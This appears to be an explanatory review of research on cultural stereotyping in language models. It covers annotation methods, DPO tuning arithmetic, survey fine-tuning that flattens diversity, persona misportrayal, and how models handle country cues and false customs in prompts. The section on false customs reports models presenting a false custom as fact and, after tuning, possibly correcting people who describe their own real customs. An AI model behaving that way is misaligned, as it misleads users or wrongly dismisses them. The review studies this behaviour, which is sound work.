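The best way to check a local custom is to ask people who live there. In CulturalBench, some questions about Welsh customs failed the first vote because people in England didn't know the answer. Chiu and colleagues sent such questions to people in Wales for a second check. For most other countries, the recruitment site didn't let them select people by region. None of these projects set out to recruit reviewers from different social classes, although a cleaner and a lawyer might disagree about what a typical family does at weekends.

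Of these measures, only the use of examples has been tested in a controlled trial, and that trial was about wording. Pilot rounds, comprehension tests, adjudication, rebuttals and regional reviewers are sensible, but the projects that used them did not compare their data with data collected without them. They also did not test whether an instruction such as "avoid stereotypes" makes any difference.

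Such a test would not be hard to run. One group of annotators would write items with the rule and another without it. Reviewers from several regions would then mark the stereotyped items, without knowing which group had written them. If 10 per cent of items were stereotyped without the rule and 5 per cent with it, the study would need about 435 items per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In practice it would need somewhat more, because items by the same person tend to resemble each other. At *Macaron*'s rate of pay, writing 870 items would cost less than 800 dollars.

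## What reaches the model's answers

A well-written item matters to users only if it changes what a model writes. Each item is a tiny part of the training text, the training method teaches the model only some of its features, and the wording of the user's question also affects the answer.

### A small share of the training text

CARE's training set has 1,513 questions in Chinese, each with two responses. At perhaps 300 tokens per response (a token is a word or part of one), that is roughly 900,000 tokens. The models that Guo and colleagues tuned on this set include Llama 3.1, which Meta had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens. CARE therefore adds less than one token for every ten million in the earlier training, and nearly everything the model has learned about Chinese weddings comes from other data.

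CARE influences the model more than its share suggests, because preference tuning comes late in training and every item pushes the model towards a certain kind of answer. Guo and colleagues saw improvements with only a quarter of the pairs. Most of the tuned models also did better on questions from BLEnD and INCLUDE, which were not in the training set. But those tests measure correctness, so they don't show whether a model trained on a careful answer about brides will answer as carefully about funerals.

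### How a pair of answers changes a model

Guo and colleagues mostly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference tuning. Take the question about the colour of the bride's dress at a Chinese wedding, with two made-up responses:

- *a*: "Red is usual in a traditional ceremony, but many brides also wear white for part of the day."
- *b*: "Brides in China wear red."

Suppose the raters preferred *a*. Let P(*a*) be the probability that the model gives response *a* to this question, and P₀(*a*) the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before the tuning. DPO adjusts the model to reduce

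Loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(*a*)/P₀(*a*)) − log(P(*b*)/P₀(*b*))])

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Guo and colleagues set to 0.1. At the start, P equals P₀, both logarithms inside the brackets are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of *a* and halves that of *b*, the brackets contain log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63.

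The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. It also falls if both become less likely, as long as *b* drops further, so a model can learn to avoid the sweeping answer without becoming more likely to give the careful one.

The formula also treats each response as a whole. Response *a* has a hedge, but it is also longer and mentions a second colour, and the pair doesn't show which of these the raters liked. Over many pairs, the model shifts towards whatever the preferred responses have in common. If raters usually choose the more detailed response, the model will learn to give more detail, and it will learn to hedge only if those responses also tend to contain hedges.

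CARE's rewritten answer about the dress is much like *a*. It describes red as usual in traditional weddings, lists white, pink and blue as other choices, and adds that some brides have both a red dress and a white one. But DPO trains the model on pairs of other responses, not on that answer. Nine language models responded to each question, native speakers rated the responses from 1 to 10, and the researchers paired the highest-rated with the lowest-rated. The raters used the rewritten answers as a reference, so the careful wording of those answers affects the model only through the ratings.

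Some developers also use the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response, and then tune the main model to get high scores from it. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models on responses about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. They changed either the cultural content or something superficial, for example by removing the name of the culture, translating the response or rephrasing it. Three models reacted mainly to the changes in content, and seven reacted more to the superficial changes. The test did not include hedges, but a reward model that barely reacts to a wrong custom seems unlikely to react to the removal of a hedge such as "many".

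### What CARE's scores measure

Tuning on CARE's pairs raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on 150 questions about Chinese culture from 3.78 to 4.88 out of 10, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 7.28 to 7.61. GPT-4o scored each answer against the reference answer, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers. The table also shows results for training the models to imitate CARE's reference answers directly, and for training them on Chinese translations of UltraFeedback, a general-purpose set of response pairs that GPT-4 had ranked.

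| Model | Before | Imitating CARE's answers | UltraFeedback pairs | CARE pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 3.81 | 4.16 | 4.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 | 5.40 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 | 6.44 | 6.38 | 6.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 2.63 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

The UltraFeedback pairs produced about a third of Llama's gain and most of Qwen's, although nobody had chosen them for their cultural content. Some of the improvement from CARE may therefore reflect better answers in general.

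Imitation, which uses the annotators' wording most directly, did worst. Across the four models and three cultures, it lowered the score in seven of twelve cases, while the CARE pairs raised it in all twelve, though only slightly in some. Imitation may have done worst because many of the reference answers are short and the scoring rewards detail.

These gains do not show that the tuned models stereotype less. Guo and colleagues told raters to consider accuracy, relevance and level of detail. Raters were to score a response below 6 if it contained wrong information, and to score correct responses higher if they gave more useful detail. A rater who accepts "brides in China wear red" as correct could give a sweeping answer a 9 if it also described the embroidery.

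The instructions given to GPT-4o came closer to testing for stereotyping. For questions about social norms and everyday life, they told it to check whether an answer took account of exceptions and avoided generalisations. But GPT-4o combined this with accuracy and all the other criteria in a single score. Llama's score on everyday life rose by 1.63 points, but it could have gained these just by getting more facts right.

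Guo and colleagues ran only one bias test, WinoGender, which checks whether a model can tell whom "he" or "she" refers to in sentences about people in various occupations. Llama scored 52.6 per cent before tuning and between 52.1 and 52.9 per cent afterwards, depending on the language of the training set. This suggests that the tuning did no harm in that respect, but the test does not measure how a model describes Chinese or Japanese people.

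To test directly whether the rewritten items change a model's answers, researchers could train the same model once on the original items and once on the rewritten ones, then compare how the two versions describe groups. Guo and colleagues did not do this, and no other study appears to have done so. They could run a small trial with the 171 items about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture that they took from earlier collections and whose answers they expanded. A model trained on the expanded answers might improve simply by writing more, so a fair trial would also need a third version of each item, as long as the rewritten one but with extra facts about the topic in place of the exceptions.

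### What happens when models learn from survey answers

A model's answers can also become more uniform even as they match a population better. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then asked each model to answer 31 survey questions as personas defined by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

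They scored the results in two ways, both based on the similarity S of two answers. For questions whose options form a scale,

S = 1 − (distance between the answers) / (number of options − 1)

On a scale of four options, two neighbouring answers have a similarity, S, of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. For other questions, S is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Alignment is the average S between the model's answer and that of the real person the persona describes. Diversity is the average of 1 − S over pairs of the model's answers for personas from different countries. The researchers multiply both by 100.

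Fine-tuning raised alignment for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but diversity fell sharply. Real respondents have a diversity of 37.9. The last column of the table gives results for models trained without the American and Australian answers.

| Model | Diversity before | After | After, without US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
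| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |

The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose 60 per cent of people in each of two countries answer "yes" to a question and 40 per cent answer "no". A model that always says "yes" has an alignment of 60 and a diversity of 0. If it instead answers at random in the same proportions as the people, its alignment falls to 52 (0.6² + 0.4²) and its diversity rises to 48, the same as the people's.

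This diversity measure compares personas from different countries, so it does not directly show how much people within one country vary. It doesn't purely measure national differences either, since people from the two identical countries in the example still score 48.

Much of the collapse came from models settling on popular answers. Real respondents used an average of 3.61 different options per question, while the fine-tuned models used between 1.06 and 1.71. Asked how often they attend religious services, 39 per cent of respondents chose the most common of seven options, and the fine-tuned models chose it far more often. However, the models did not always choose the most common answer. Asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 54 per cent of respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" for every persona. Zhang, Xu and Zhang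 suggest that this is a safe middle position, close to most people's answers, but always answering "somewhat" would have scored higher on their own similarity measure.

The uniformity may depend partly on how a program draws answers from a model. Even if a model had accurately learned that 39 per cent of people choose an option, more than choose any other, a program that always took the most likely answer would get that option every time.

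The study shows that a rise in agreement with a population can hide a large loss of variation. However, it trained models on survey responses, in which each person ticks one option and cannot write "it depends", and did not test rewritten questions and answers. A model trained on conditional answers could describe both sides of a split in every reply. If it gave everyone the same balanced description, this kind of measure would record no diversity. The study also covers only supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning may have a different effect.

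### Speaking for a group

Earlier models also produced flattened portrayals. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to speak as members of 16 American groups defined by race, sex, age or disability. They compared the answers with those of 3,200 people, some of whom belonged to the group in question and some of whom were outsiders imitating it.

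For several groups, the models' answers were more like those of outsiders than those of group members. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned not being able to see pictures of the crowds at the border. The researchers attribute this to the training text, in which phrases such as "a blind person" often come from people who aren't blind, while blind people writing about immigration seldom mention their sight. When the researchers replaced "a Black man" in the prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. Text about nationalities may have the same problem, since people in China, for example, have little reason to begin a sentence with "we Chinese".

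The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. The researchers sorted answers into five categories, and GPT-4's 100 answers to a question typically fell into only three of them. Making its choice of words more random did not solve this, because the text turned into nonsense before it became as varied as people's answers.

Their explanation for the lack of variety is less convincing. They argue that models learn to produce the most probable text, and that newer models trained in the same way will therefore be just as flat. But the standard training loss penalises a model that exaggerates the majority. If *pᵢ* is the share of people who give answer *i*, and *qᵢ* the probability that the model assigns to it, the average loss is

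−Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*

A model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the population. For a population split 60/30/10, a model with exactly those probabilities has a loss of 0.90, while one that assigns 90, 5 and 5 per cent has a loss of 1.26. Flattening must therefore have other causes, such as skewed training text or later tuning. The researchers suspect later tuning in the GPT models, whose answers were especially uniform. If they are right, developers may be able to reduce flattening by changing how they tune a model.

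### Naming the country

A user can get a more local answer by saying where they live. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but it answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan.

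They measured this gap with questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali that each had one American and one local answer. Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer about 35 percentage points more often when the question was in English with "I live in Turkey" added than when it was in Turkish with no country named. For the larger Gemma 2 27B, the gap was 22 points. Even one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed most of the gap.

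But naming the country also made longer texts more alike. The researchers had five models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts, with and without the country's name, and measured how similar the stories were. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o increase could be chance. A language model that compared the stories also judged those with a named country to be more stereotyped. No people from these countries rated the stories, and a model might call a story stereotyped merely because it is recognisably Turkish. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that adding a country's name to a prompt usually favours majority or prototypical answers.

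Veselovsky and colleagues also tried to make Gemma 2 9B's output more local without naming a country in the prompt. They calculated how the model's internal activity differed between prompts that named a country and prompts that didn't, then added that difference as it wrote. The resulting stories were nearly as varied as those written with no country named, and the judging model rated them less stereotyped than those written with one named. This could be because the method has a weaker effect, since the model chose the local city in 80 per cent of questions, compared with 100 per cent when the prompt named the country. But the judging model also rated the stories as more faithful to the culture, which a weaker effect alone would not explain.

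Users often give away their country without stating it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests models on scripted conversations in which the user drops hints, for example by mentioning the French shop Fnac. The user then asks about something in a picture, such as a temperature, and the model should answer in the units of the user's country. When asked to name the country, the best model of each family was right about 80 per cent of the time after one hint and almost always after two, but the models used the right units much less often. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering greatly improved the results, and the larger models then used the right units nearly as often as they named the right country.

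This is sensible for units, because practically everyone in France uses Celsius, but it is riskier for customs. If a model deduces from a shop's name that a user is French and then assumes she greets friends with a kiss, it is applying a national average to one person. Miao and colleagues chose units partly for this reason, and warn that too much personalisation can perpetuate stereotypes. A similar two-step prompt led GPT-5.6 Luna to find group differences where there were none.

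### How often current models stereotype nations

The most direct measurements are the reviews of GPT-4's answers about Ethiopia and GPT-4o's statements about Japan, and Veselovsky and colleagues' comparison of stories. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Research from 2026 covers newer models but mostly does not measure stereotypes about nations. Miao and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 on units of measurement. *IndoBias* and *BanglaBBQ* each concentrate on stereotypes about groups within a single country. None of these studies counted how often the leading commercial models of late 2026 make stereotyped statements about nations in ordinary answers. The rate may have fallen as models improved, or developers' instructions to avoid stereotypes may have replaced some of the clichés with vagueness.

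### When the prompt contains a false custom

A careful item can also reach an answer without training if a program looks it up and adds it to the prompt, as many chatbots do when they search the web or a database. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested how models use such statements. Its benchmark, CultureLens, contains 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries, based on the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present. According to the guide, people there don't open gifts immediately, so the host should put it aside.

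The researchers varied what the prompt contained and had two other models judge whether the advice fitted the documented custom. The table shows the percentage of answers judged to fit.

| Added to the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country and true custom | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false custom | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

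Stating the true custom in the prompt had a much larger effect than training did. When Arif and colleagues fine-tuned the models on good answers, the share of correct answers when the prompt gave only the country rose to between 70 and 78 per cent for countries in the training set, still well below the results with the custom in the prompt. A developer with a few thousand careful items may therefore get better results by looking them up when a user asks than by training on them.

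But a false statement affects the answers just as strongly. With the false custom in the prompt, all three models did worse than with no information, and most of their answers presented the custom as fact. When the researchers blocked Llama's access to the false custom while it was answering, it gave the documented answer to 89 per cent of the questions it had previously got right when given only the country. When it could read the false custom, it did so for 26 per cent, so a lack of knowledge was not the main reason for the errors.

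The models' answers depended heavily on how the prompt presented the claim. When it attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, no model gave the documented answer more than 7.5 per cent of the time. When the user added a word of doubt, the figures rose to 43 per cent for Llama, 60 for Gemma and 91 for Qwen. Models evidently respond to signs of uncertainty in a prompt, so hedges in the documents they look up might have an effect too. Arif and colleagues tested hearsay and open doubt, but not words such as "many" or "usually".

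Fine-tuning on correct answers alone made the problem worse. The share of cases in which Llama resisted the false custom fell from 17 to 6 per cent, even though the model knew more about the countries after tuning. Adding examples in which the model corrects a false custom before giving advice raised resistance to between 85 and 92 per cent, and worked equally well for eight countries that were not in the training set. But the models then followed true customs 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before any tuning.

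Arif and colleagues note that a model that accepts whatever the prompt claims can spread falsehoods about a culture, but one that has learned to resist such claims may dismiss people who describe a real custom of their own community.

The benchmark's design makes the second danger greater than the loss of 5 to 7 points suggests. "Gifts are not opened immediately upon receiving" is itself a generalisation about some 280 million Indonesians, and the researchers made the false custom by reversing it. They acknowledge that a national guide leaves out differences between regions, generations and communities. If someone truthfully says that their family in Jakarta opens presents at once, a model tuned on these examples might correct them.
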